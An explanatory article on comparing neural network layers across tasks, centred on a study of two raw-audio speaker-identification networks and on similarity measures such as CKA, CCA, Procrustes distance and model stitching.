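# Why the later layers of neural networks depend on the task, and what this means for comparing networks

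## Layers, features and why units must be matched before networks can be compared

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sound recording, into an output, such as the speaker's name, through a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer uses adjustable numbers called weights to combine the numbers from the previous layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs for a set of examples.

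Two networks trained on different problems often develop similar early layers but quite different later ones. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues reported this for networks that classify photographs in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Afonja, Bourtoule and colleagues found a version of this in two networks that identify speakers from raw sound in *Generative Extraction of Audio Classifiers for Speaker Identification* (2022).

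Researchers compare networks layer by layer for several reasons. Kornblith and colleagues wanted to know whether networks of one design come out alike when training starts from different random weights, whether the layers of one design have counterparts in another, and how much the training data change the result. Neuroscientists make the same kind of comparison between brains and networks. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that neuroscientists who draw inferences from these comparisons assume that a layer's pattern of activity reflects the computation the network performs. Afonja and colleagues were concerned with security. An attacker can copy a network by sending it queries and training an imitation on the answers, which is easier if some layers come out the same whatever the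 training data.

Do the later layers really fail to match, or does the method of comparison miss a match? If they do fail to match, is the cause the task or some other difference between the two networks? And what can we learn about what a network computes from a match, or from the lack of one?

### A convolutional network on raw sound

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, one second of sound is 16,000 numbers. Many audio systems first convert the list into a spectrogram, which shows the frequencies present at each moment. The speaker-identification networks of Afonja and colleagues skip that step and take about one second of the raw recording as input.

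They are convolutional networks, which means that their main working part is the filter: a short list of weights that slides along the input. A first-layer filter in these networks has 32 weights, so it covers 32 samples, or two thousandths of a second. At each position the network multiplies every sample under the filter by the corresponding weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The resulting number is an activation. Then the filter moves along by a fixed step, the stride, and the calculation repeats. For a filter of length L with weights w, bias b, stride S and non-linear function σ, the activation at position m (counting from 0) is

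y(m) = σ( b + w(1)·x(mS + 1) + w(2)·x(mS + 2) + … + w(L)·x(mS + L) )

A filter built this way can detect a tone. If its weights rise and fall at the same rate as the sound wave, the peaks line up at some positions, where nearly all the products are positive and the activation is large. A wave of a very different frequency gives products that mostly cancel. Many first-layer filters in the speaker networks seem to work like this, each matching roughly a single band of frequencies.

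A layer is a set of units that all take the same input. Each unit is one output channel of the layer, which in a convolutional layer is the output of one filter at all its positions. Layers in the speaker networks have between 128 and 512 units. A unit's feature is the input pattern that makes it respond strongly. A unit in the second layer has weights on every channel of the first, so it can respond to combinations, such as two frequencies that occur together.

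The last layer differs from the earlier ones because its shape is determined by the labels. A speaker-identification network needs one score per speaker. *Wav2Letter* (2016) describes a speech recogniser that ends in one score per letter.

### How far back a unit reaches

The receptive field of an activation is the stretch of input that can affect it, and this stretch grows with depth. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows that its size is 1 plus a term for each layer, equal to the filter length minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers below it. Larger strides widen the receptive field considerably. In an example from *Multi-Span Acoustic Modelling using Raw Waveform Signals* (2019), three neighbouring outputs of a five-sample filter cover 7 samples when the stride is 1 and 13 when it is 4.

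For example, *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) introduced a widely used speech model whose front end has seven convolutional layers of 512 filters each. The first-layer filters cover 10 samples and move 5 at a time. A second-layer filter spans three neighbouring first-layer outputs, which start 5 samples apart, so it covers 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 samples. Applying the formula to the higher layers gives the right-hand columns below.

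| Layer | Filter length (in outputs of the layer below) | Stride | Receptive field in samples | In milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 80 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 160 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 240 | 15 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 400 | 25 |

The last two rows agree with *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor* (2023), where removing the seventh layer cuts the receptive field from 25 to 15 milliseconds. These figures are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) that only a fraction of the theoretical field has much influence on a unit, and that this influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve.

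Depth therefore lets later units detect longer and more complicated features. It doesn't by itself explain why those features differ between tasks, since two networks of the same design have the same receptive fields whatever they train on.

### A representation is a table

To compare two layers, a researcher feeds the same probe inputs to both networks and records each layer's activations in a table. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. This table is the layer's representation. The rows of the two tables must correspond to the same inputs, but the tables can have different numbers of columns, so a layer of 128 units can be compared with a layer of 512.

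For sound, a convolutional unit produces a sequence of activations for each recording. The wav2vec 2.0 front end turns one second of sound into 49 time steps, a count that *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) checked by running the front end. With 512 units, that makes 25,088 numbers for a single input. A researcher can average each unit over time and keep one row per recording, treat each time step as a separate input and get 49 rows, or put all the numbers in one row of 25,088 columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of comparison methods, assumes that the activations have already been flattened in some such way. Averaging discards the timing of each unit's response, so two units that fire at different moments in a word may look alike.

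### Why unit 5 need not correspond to unit 5

Comparing two tables column by column, unit 1 with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2, does not work. To see why, suppose network A has three units, takes two numbers as input and uses the ReLU. Its output is the sum of the three activations, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. Network B is network A with its first and third units swapped, along with their outgoing weights. Both receive the input (3, 1).

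| Network | Position | Incoming weights | Bias | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A | 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A | 3 | (1, 1) | −1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 1 | (1, 1) | −1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 3 | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both networks output 12, and their outputs match for any other input too, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The outgoing weights do have to move with their units. If we swapped the units but left the outgoing weights in place, the output would be 6 − 1 + 6 = 11. Although A and B compute the same function, a column-by-column comparison would report that two of the three units differ.

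Theiss and colleagues write the general rule for a layer of N units with incoming weights **w**, biases b and outgoing weights **a**. For any reordering π of the units,

Σ **a**(π(j)) · σ( **w**(π(j))·**x** + b(π(j)) ) = Σ **a**(j) · σ( **w**(j)·**x** + b(j) ), with j running from 1 to N on both sides.

*Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes that the channels of a convolutional layer can be reordered in the same way. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) adds that each hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can be reordered independently of the others. A layer of three units has 6 possible orders and a layer of 128 has about 4 × 10²¹⁵, and the network computes the same function with any of them.

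Ordinary training does not favor any of these orders. The initial weights of all the units in a layer are usually drawn at random from the same distribution, and the training rule treats every position alike, so a filter for some low frequency is as likely to end up at position 5 as at position 90. Afonja and colleagues say that even where their two speaker networks contain related filters, these "will likely be permuted", so the filters must be paired before any comparison.

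Some units do correspond by number across networks. The labels fix the order of the output units, so the twelfth output is the score for the twelfth speaker. Two networks that start from the same initial weights may well share some of their numbering too, since whatever first made unit 5 more likely to learn a feature was present in both.

In a ReLU network, the scale of a unit's response is as arbitrary as the unit's order. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged. The third unit of network A would then have an activation of 6 and an outgoing weight of 1.5, and would still contribute 9. With a non-linear function that is symmetric about zero, such as the hyperbolic tangent, even the sign of a unit's response is arbitrary. A sensible comparison of two units therefore measures whether their responses rise and fall together over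 the inputs, regardless of how large those responses are.

*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) describes two broad approaches to this problem. Some methods look for an explicit mapping from the units of one network to those of the other; pairing filters is the simplest case. Others compute how similar the responses to each pair of inputs are within each network, then compare these similarities between networks, without matching units. Both kinds of method must pass a minimum test given in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022): shuffling the columns of one table must not change the measured distance between the two tables.

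### What counts as a different task

In the strict sense, a task is the combination of inputs, labels and training objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve), so changing any of them gives a different task. In everyday usage, people apply the word more loosely, without distinguishing between several situations.

Two networks are a same-task pair if they train on the same data with the same labels and objective, and differ only in their random initial weights. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten such networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared them with one another.

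Two speaker-identification networks can also have different tasks in the strict sense, although most people would say they have the same one. Afonja and colleagues studied a pair in which one network trained on LibriSpeech, which consists of people reading audiobooks aloud, and the other on VoxCeleb, which consists of clips from YouTube interviews. Each had 1,251 speakers to tell apart, but the speakers and recordings were different, so this is a cross-task pair. A mismatch between the two networks could come from the voices or from the recording conditions.

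One can also keep the inputs and change only the labels. LibriSpeech began as a corpus for speech recognition, but Afonja and colleagues labelled it by speaker instead. One could train one network on those recordings to identify the speaker and another to transcribe the words. The character of a voice helps with the first task but is largely a nuisance in the second. This pair is a cleaner test of whether labels shape the later layers, because the recordings are identical.

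When two tasks differ most, the inputs, the labels and the kind of problem all change, as when one network reads house numbers in photographs and another recognises animals and vehicles. Differences between those two networks are hard to attribute to any particular cause. The training objective can also vary. For example, *wav2vec 2.0* describes training that begins with unlabelled recordings.

Networks trained on different tasks usually also start from different random initial weights, which can change more than the order of their units. Theiss and colleagues trained tiny ReLU networks, with two hidden units each, on XOR, the problem of giving 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Different initial weights led to six distinct solutions, which fell into two families. Networks from opposite families solve the problem by computing different functions, so no reordering or rescaling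 of units could turn one into the other, and the patterns of similarity they produce among the inputs are nearly uncorrelated. A failed match between the later layers of networks trained on different tasks is therefore hard to interpret until someone has measured how well the same layers match in networks trained on the same task.

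## The audio experiment: filters that pair up in early layers and not in later ones

Afonja and colleagues looked for similar filters in their two speaker networks, one trained on LibriSpeech's audiobooks and the other on VoxCeleb's interviews. They found plausible pairs in the first three layers but had little success in the fourth and fifth. In a separate test, they started a new network with the first few layers of a trained one. A trained first layer helped regardless of which recordings it was trained on, but further layers helped only if they came from a network trained on the original data.

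### One design, two sets of speakers

Both networks use a design from a 2018 blog post by Oscar Knagg. It has four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, whose units each have one weight for every number they receive, rather than sliding along the input. Layer 5, the first fully connected layer, has 128 units, and layer 6 produces the 1,251 speaker scores.

Both copies had the same training settings. The training set had about 83,000 clips for LibriSpeech, or 66 per speaker, and somewhat more than 90,000 for VoxCeleb. Each training input was a random window from one of these clips. The LibriSpeech network identified the correct speaker on 94.33% of test clips, and the VoxCeleb network on 64.89%. Guessing would be correct less than 0.1% of the time, so both networks learned a great deal.

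### Searching for the sound that most excites a filter

The 32 weights of a first-layer filter form a short wave, so a researcher can plot them and see which frequencies they match. This doesn't work for a fourth-layer filter, because its weights multiply the outputs of third-layer filters rather than samples of sound. Afonja and colleagues therefore used activation maximisation, which keeps the trained weights fixed and adjusts the input until the chosen filter responds as strongly as possible.

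*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic form. If a(x) is a unit's activation for the input x, the search looks for the x that makes a(x) largest by repeating the step

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. The derivative has one entry for each sample of the sound, which shows whether raising or lowering that sample would increase the activation, and by how much. Training uses the same kind of calculation, except that it changes the weights and leaves the input alone.

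A convolutional filter produces a whole sequence of activations, so Afonja and colleagues took a(x) to be their mean. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Fill the input with random numbers.
2. Compute the filter's mean activation and its derivatives, and scale the list of derivatives to a standard length.
3. Move the input in that direction, then bring any sample that has left the range from −1 to 1 back to the nearest limit. Without this limit, the search could keep raising the activation by making the sound louder.
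4. After 100 such steps, carry on with an input 1.8 times longer. There are five rounds in all, which take the input from about a third of its normal length to a little over three times that length.

The search can easily miss the sound that activates a filter most. Activation usually has many peaks, and the search climbs one near its starting point. *Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Polyphonic Sound Event Detection* (2017), which applied the method to networks that detect everyday sounds, warns that it can get stuck on a weak peak. Two searches from different random starts might produce different sounds for the same filter. Afonja and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so some of the mismatch between their networks could be noise from the search. Running the search twice on every filter of a single network would show how much.

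The resulting sounds also may not resemble speech. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes the same problem with images, where extreme pixels and fine repetitive patterns can produce high activations even though no real picture looks like that. Researchers often add a penalty that favors natural-looking results, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cautions that hand-made constraints may introduce biases. Afonja and colleagues mention only one constraint, the limit on the size of each sample. The sound that activates a filter most strongly may therefore be a poor guide to how the filter responds to real voices, and two filters that respond alike to speech could be activated most strongly by quite different sounds.

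### Ten numbers for each filter

To compare the sounds, Afonja and colleagues reduced each one to ten numbers, one for each of ten frequency bands on the mel scale. This scale follows human hearing, so its bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. For every filter in one network, they then picked the filter in the other network whose ten numbers were closest by cosine distance. This distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v:

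cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₁₀v₁₀) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of u's entries. Multiplying a list by a constant leaves the cosine unchanged, so the comparison ignores loudness and depends only on the mix of frequencies.

Here is an example with three bands (low, middle and high) instead of ten.

| Filter in network A | Candidate in network B | Cosine | Cosine distance |
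|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.97 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the products add up to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and dividing by the two lengths, 0.825 and 0.762, gives a cosine of 0.99. The filter that prefers low frequencies has a clear partner. The broad filter (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) doesn't, because its two candidates tie, although one favours the middle band and the other the high band. Both of their scores are very high, but so are the scores of almost any two broad filters, so they are weak evidence that the filters detect the same thing.

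This is a bigger problem in later layers, where the preferred sounds are broader. The ten numbers also leave out the order of events, so a rising whistle and a falling one can get the same description. That hardly matters for a first-layer filter, which covers two thousandths of a second, but a fourth-layer filter covers a longer stretch of sound and could respond only to the rise. So the ten numbers probably describe filters less accurately in deeper layers, even when two networks share a task, and this method might miss a fourth-layer filter's true counterpart.

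Ten bands are too coarse to distinguish even some pure tones by cosine similarity. With ten overlapping bands between 0 and 8,000 Hz on a common version of the mel scale, tones at 6,500 and 7,500 Hz both fall only in the top band, so their cosine similarity is 1.

The method also lets several filters share a partner. If network A has five filters for low frequencies and network B has only one, all five can pair with it and look like good matches. Some sounds contained very low frequencies that matched almost any filter, and Afonja and colleagues removed these before pairing. They don't say how many they removed from each layer.

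### Pairs in three layers, then trouble

Afonja and colleagues show a random selection of matched pairs from each of the first five layers. The random choice is a point in the experiment's favor, since it would have been easy to print only the best ones. They present the pairs from layers 1 to 3 without any warning. For layers 4 and 5, they note that matching "does not work well as features are more task dependent". That note includes an explanation as well as a result, but the pictures can only support the result. (The captions also describe the pairs as "minimizing the cosine similarity", which would join each filter to its worst match. The text of the appendix has cosine distance, so this must be a slip.)

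The paper doesn't report the average distance for each layer or the number of good pairs. The judgement that filters pair up in layer 3 but not in layer 4 comes from looking at pictures, and other people might place the cutoff at a different layer.

The first-layer result fits with work on other kinds of sound. *Understanding Audio Pattern Using Convolutional Neural Network From Raw Waveforms* (2016) found that first-layer filters trained on environmental sounds behave much like band-pass filters, which let through one range of frequencies and suppress the rest. It cites earlier speech recognition studies that found the same. So networks trained for quite different tasks have learned first layers that split sound into frequency bands.

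First-layer filters can also be messier than these. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, trained a standard convolutional network to identify LibriSpeech speakers and plotted the frequency responses of its first-layer filters. Some looked noisy, and others had several separate bands. The network still misclassified only 1.00% of test sentences, so it evidently didn't need clean filters. Its filters had 251 weights instead of 32, and it trained on only 12 to 15 seconds of speech per speaker. Ravanelli and Bengio say that messy filters are especially common when training data are scarce, which may be why the filters in the two speaker networks look cleaner.

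Activation maximisation could also make filters look more selective than they are. It searches for the sound that raises a filter's activation most, so for a filter with one strong band and one weak band, the result may show mainly the strong one. When Afonja and colleagues instead fed sine waves of many frequencies to one first-layer filter, it showed a main response and small spikes at harmonically related frequencies.

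The short filters also make first-layer pairs likely even if the two networks have little in common. A filter of 32 samples, at 16,000 samples a second, can't separate frequencies much closer together than 16,000 / 32 = 500 Hz. That leaves room for about 16 distinct bands between 0 and 8,000 Hz, and the first layer has at least 128 filters. If most filters respond to a single band and both networks cover the whole range, nearly every filter will have a close match in the other network. The two first layers are alike in this case, since both split sound into frequency bands, but the number of good pairs shows little beyond that.

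### The explanation by frequency contours

Afonja and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because the deeper layers must represent each speaker's "frequency contour" to identify who is speaking. Contours differ from person to person, so a network trained on audiobook readers would learn different deep features from one trained on people in interviews.

They don't define the term. It could mean how the pitch of a person's speech rises and falls over a sentence, or the typical balance of high and low frequencies in a voice, which depends partly on the shape of the speaker's throat and mouth. Elsewhere they use "contour" for the features of a voice as opposed to the words spoken, which fits either reading.

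Evidence from other networks counts against the melody interpretation. In *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Speaker Recognition Do Not Learn Supra-Segmental Temporal Features*, Neururer, Dellwo and Stadelmann (2023) devised a test of how much a network's success depends on rhythm and melody. They found that various speaker-recognition networks do not model these sufficiently, even when the researchers tried to force them to. If the same holds for Knagg's design, the contour is more likely to be the balance of frequencies.

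On either reading, the explanation is a conjecture. Afonja and colleagues don't identify any fourth-layer filter that follows a particular speaker's contour, or show that the filters without partners are the ones that do. Each speaker's clips appear in both the training and test sets, so a network could also do well by using other features, such as the sound of a speaker's microphone or room.

### Giving a new network the first layers of a trained one

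The layer-handover test can also be used on audio. Afonja and colleagues trained a new network to reproduce the answers of a target, the LibriSpeech network, which had the same design. They trained it on VoxCeleb clips and the scores that the target gave them, then measured its accuracy on LibriSpeech speakers. Without help, the new network reached 64.80% in one of their runs, compared with the target's 94.33%, which left about 30 percentage points to gain.

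They then repeated the training, starting the new network with the first layer of an already trained network (the donor), then with its first two layers, and so on up to the last layer before the speaker scores. The donor had trained on all of LibriSpeech, on part of it, or on VoxCeleb.

The new network's accuracy rose sharply when it received layer 1, whichever donor the layer came from. When the donor had trained on all of LibriSpeech, accuracy kept improving as the new network received more layers, with three large jumps in all. With the other donors, it levelled off after the first jump. Afonja and colleagues conclude that the first layer is much the same whatever data the network trains on, and that later layers depend more on the task.

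The first-layer gain is good evidence that the layer is useful across datasets, but it may partly reflect how hard first layers are to train. Ravanelli and Bengio point out that the first layer of a raw-sound network is more prone to vanishing gradients, where the training signal becomes very weak as it passes back through the layers above. Any reasonably good first layer would then greatly help a new network, even if it differed in detail from the target's.

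The later-layer result is harder to interpret because the donor trained on all of LibriSpeech seems to have been the target itself. If so, the new network was given parts of the network it had to imitate, and the layers above them could match the target exactly by learning its remaining weights. A second LibriSpeech donor, trained from different initial weights, would have shown how much of the advantage came from the data, but the experiment doesn't include one.

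The donors trained on part of LibriSpeech learned from the same style of recording as the target, but their later layers gave no further gain either. This suggests that the difference between audiobooks and interviews is not the whole explanation. However, these donors had less training data, so their later layers may have been worse.

Accuracy levelled off and did not fall, which shows that VoxCeleb's later layers gave no extra head start to a network that was already learning from VoxCeleb clips. It doesn't show that those layers are useless for other speakers. Afonja and colleagues describe the donated layers as starting weights and don't say whether training could still change them. If it could, training may have overwritten whatever didn't help. If the layers were fixed, they supported the imitation about as well as freshly trained ones, which would be surprising if they were useful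 only for VoxCeleb's own speakers.

The two experiments also place the change at different layers. Filters seem to pair up through layer 3, but only layer 1 of the VoxCeleb network gives a gain. The pairing may be too lenient, matching filters in layers 2 and 3 that look alike in ten frequency bands but differ in ways that matter to the layers above. Or those layers may really be similar but easy to learn from VoxCeleb clips, so starting with them already trained doesn't help. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, so "early" could mean one layer or three.

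### The same test on images

Afonja and colleagues also ran the handover test on an image network for comparison. The target read house numbers in photographs from the SVHN collection. The new network learned to imitate it using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and each donor had trained on one of the two collections. This time accuracy rose almost in a straight line as the new network received more layers, and the choice of donor made little difference.

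This contrast is surprising because reading digits and recognising objects seem much further apart than identifying two groups of English speakers, so one might expect the image layers to depend more on the task. Afonja and colleagues link the difference to the type of input. Image networks build on edges, corners and textures formed by neighbouring pixels. In sound, two frequencies that differ by a factor of two are often related and sound similar to us, although far apart on a frequency scale.

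But the networks and their training procedures also differed. The image network was a WideResNet with 28 layers, while the audio network had six, so each additional layer was a much smaller share of the image network. The WideResNet also has shortcut connections, which add a block's input directly to its output. Information from early layers can therefore reach later ones with less alteration, which might make a partly unsuitable set of layers easier to build on. The results show that a large drop in usefulness after layer 1 is not universal, but we can't tell from them whether sound or the small network caused the drop.

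### How different the two tasks were

Both audio networks identify speakers, so "task-dependent" here refers only to differences in the voices and the recording conditions. Filter pairing can't separate the effects of these two differences. Afonja and colleagues describe VoxCeleb as the more varied collection, with a wider range of accents, ages, ethnicities and professions, and recordings made in many environments.

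The gap in accuracy is a further difficulty. The VoxCeleb network fails on more than a third of its clips, so its fourth and fifth layers may contain poorly formed features that would have no counterpart in any good network. Afonja and colleagues suspected its low accuracy when another of their experiments went badly with this network as the target, and they planned to try again with a stronger one. Low accuracy may also have affected the filter pairs. A VoxCeleb network with an accuracy near 94% might have paired better in layer 4, or it might have developed more specialised features and paired worse.

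Afonja and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their results apply to other audio tasks, such as recognising musical genres or city noises. *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence from more varied tasks. It describes networks of nearly the same design trained to tag music, recognise spoken commands and label traffic and warning sounds. The researchers used activation maximisation on every layer to find the sound that most strongly activated each filter, then sorted each layer's filters by the frequency at which that sound was strongest.

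All three networks had more filters for low frequencies than for high ones, roughly following the mel scale, but the music network had more low-frequency filters than the speech network. The filters trained on traffic and warning sounds had simpler patterns, concentrated at lower frequencies. Lee and colleagues attribute the simpler patterns to the simplicity of the sounds.

Their comparison is also by eye, and it covers whole layers rather than pairs of individual filters. An earlier paper from the same group, *Sample-level Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Music Auto-tagging Using Raw Waveforms* (2017), calls the filter estimates from this method "still noisy". The recordings changed along with the labels, so either could have caused the differences Lee and colleagues saw.

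## Four meanings of a match, and how they disagree

Afonja and colleagues paired single filters by the sounds that activate them most. Kornblith and colleagues compared whole layers without pairing units, measuring whether two layers represent the same pairs of photographs as similar. They found that image networks trained on different datasets differ mainly in their later layers. Two layers can match well on one of these tests and poorly on the other.

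*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* cites a count of more than 30 proposed measures for comparing networks. Each of the most widely used measures tests for a unit match, a linear match, a geometric match or interchangeability.

In the formulas below, X is the table of responses from a layer of network A, with n rows (one per input) and p columns (one per unit). Y is the table from network B for the same n inputs. We centre both tables by subtracting each column's average from its entries. The size of a table, ‖X‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.

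### Unit match

Two units match if their responses rise and fall together over the inputs. The correlation between unit i of network A and unit j of network B measures this:

r(i, j) = Σₖ X(k, i) · Y(k, j) / ( ‖Xᵢ‖ · ‖Yⱼ‖ ), with k running over the n inputs

Here Xᵢ is the ith column of X. The score is the highest average correlation that any one-to-one pairing of units gives. It does not depend on the order of the units, the scale of each unit's response or any constant added to that response.

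One-to-one pairing needs layers of equal width. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) extends it to unequal widths by splitting a unit's match among several partners. In a comparison of 128 units with 512, each unit in the narrower layer is matched to the equivalent of four units in the wider one.

### Linear match

Network A might have one unit for the pitch of a voice, while network B has two units whose difference gives the pitch. No single unit in B matches A's unit, but the information is there, and B's next layer can extract it because it starts by taking weighted sums. A linear match allows for this by predicting every unit of one layer from a weighted sum of all the units in the other:

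R²(X → Y) = 1 − min ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖², where the minimum is over all tables of weights W

The score is the share of Y's variance that the prediction explains, and 1 is perfect. The score can change depending on which layer predicts the other. If B's layer is A's layer with half the units missing, A predicts B perfectly, but B may predict A badly.

This score stays the same under any change to X that a further weighted sum could undo. It is more sensitive to changes in Y, because units with large responses count for more. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, instead correlate each unit of Y with its prediction and average the correlations, so every unit counts equally.

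Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older related method, treats the two layers symmetrically. It finds the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. CCA weights all directions equally, even those in which the responses barely vary, so noise can affect it badly. Two variants try to fix this: SVCCA (2017) first discards the directions with the least variance, usually keeping 99% of the total, and PWCCA (2018) gives more weight to the more important directions.

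### Geometric match

Geometric measures compare the arrangement of responses in each network, without pairing units or fitting predictions. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, computes the distance between the responses to every pair of inputs, separately in each network. For n inputs, this gives two lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances, and the score is the correlation between the lists. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) points out that the researcher still has to choose the type of distance and the type of correlation.

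Centred kernel alignment (CKA) fixes both choices. Its usual form, linear CKA, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

The table XᵀY has one entry for every pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B, and the entry is large if the two vary together. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator can also be computed by multiplying each pair of inputs' similarity in A by their similarity in B, then adding up the products. CKA is therefore high when the same pairs of inputs are similar in both A and B.

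Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one table until it lies as close as possible to the other. With both tables scaled to size 1, the distance is

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖, where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q

If the widths differ, the narrower table gets extra columns of zeros. The formula d² = 2 − 2s converts the distance d into a similarity s between 0 and 1.

Rotating or reflecting a network's activations, shifting them by a constant, or rescaling all units by the same factor doesn't change CKA or Procrustes scores. The same is true of RSA scores if RSA uses straight-line distance. Stretching the activations more in some directions than in others can change all three scores.

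Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore stretching. Raghu and colleagues, who proposed SVCCA, argued that it should, because the next layer can undo any invertible linear change and leave the network's output the same. Kornblith and colleagues replied that stretching affects training, since a network learns fastest from the directions in which its activations vary most. Rotating the activations doesn't affect how well the next layer learns, because its random initial weights usually favour no direction. Both arguments can be right, because Raghu's is about what the next layer could compute and Kornblith's is about what it would readily learn.

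### Small examples with different verdicts

Suppose a layer has two independent units, u₁ and u₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees gives two new units:

v₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and v₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2

Each new unit is an even mixture of the old ones. The best pairing joins u₁ to v₁ and u₂ to v₂, and both correlations are 1/√2, or about 0.71. The linear match is perfect, because weighted sums of v₁ and v₂ recover the original units. For CKA, XᵀX, YᵀY and XᵀY all have Frobenius norm n√2, so the score is 2n²/2n² = 1.

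Suppose u₁ stays the same and u₂ shrinks to a tenth of its size. Correlation does not depend on the size of a response, so the unit match and the linear match are both perfect. CKA falls to 0.71, because the numerator is n²(1² + 0.1²) = 1.01n², while ‖XᵀX‖ is 1.414n and ‖YᵀY‖ is very nearly n, which gives 1.01/1.414.

CKA can also miss a difference between layers. Suppose the shrunken layer (u₁, u₂/10) is compared with a layer (u₁, w/10), where w also has variance 1 but is unrelated to either u₁ or u₂. Half the units in each layer have no counterpart in the other, yet CKA is almost 1 because those units have so little variance.

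| Measure | Layer rotated by 45° | One unit shrunk tenfold | Weak unit replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit match (average correlation) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Linear match (R²) | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| CCA (average correlation) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 | 0.9999 |
| Procrustes similarity (s) | 1 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Small differences in procedure can change these results. Wu and colleagues rotate one table onto the other as above, but report the average correlation between units instead of the remaining distance, so their Procrustes score for the shrunken layer would be 1, not 0.77.

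### Interchangeability

The measures above compare tables of responses. Stitching tests whether one network can use the other's responses. A researcher cuts both networks at some layer and joins the early part of A to the later part of B with a new connecting layer. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, write the joined network as

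F(x) = T( S( R(x) ) )

where R is the early part of A, S is the connecting layer and T is the later part of B. Only S can change, and both halves stay frozen. The score is the accuracy of the joined network compared with that of B.

The connecting layer has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn to solve the task by itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) requires the layer to be flexible enough for non-trivial mappings without making the joined network more capable than its two halves. Csiszárik and colleagues use a linear map plus a constant. In a convolutional network, this map replaces each channel with a weighted sum of all channels at the same position.

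There are two ways to find the map S. Direct matching uses the weights that best predict B's activations from A's, as in a linear match. Task-loss matching runs inputs through the whole joined network and trains S so that the network produces the right outputs. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both on three designs of image network, using pairs of networks that differed only in their initial weights. Task-loss matching usually came close to the original accuracy. Direct matching did much worse, and accuracy collapsed at several layers.

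Direct matching can fail because it minimises total error without regard to which errors matter to the later part of B. A small error in a direction that separates two classes can do more damage than a large one elsewhere. When Csiszárik and colleagues started from the directly matched map and trained it on the task, R² fell as the joined network improved.

Their worst results with task-loss matching came from cutting ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, after its first convolutional layer. The joined network still kept 80% of B's accuracy. So even the rule that early layers match best can depend on how one measures a match.

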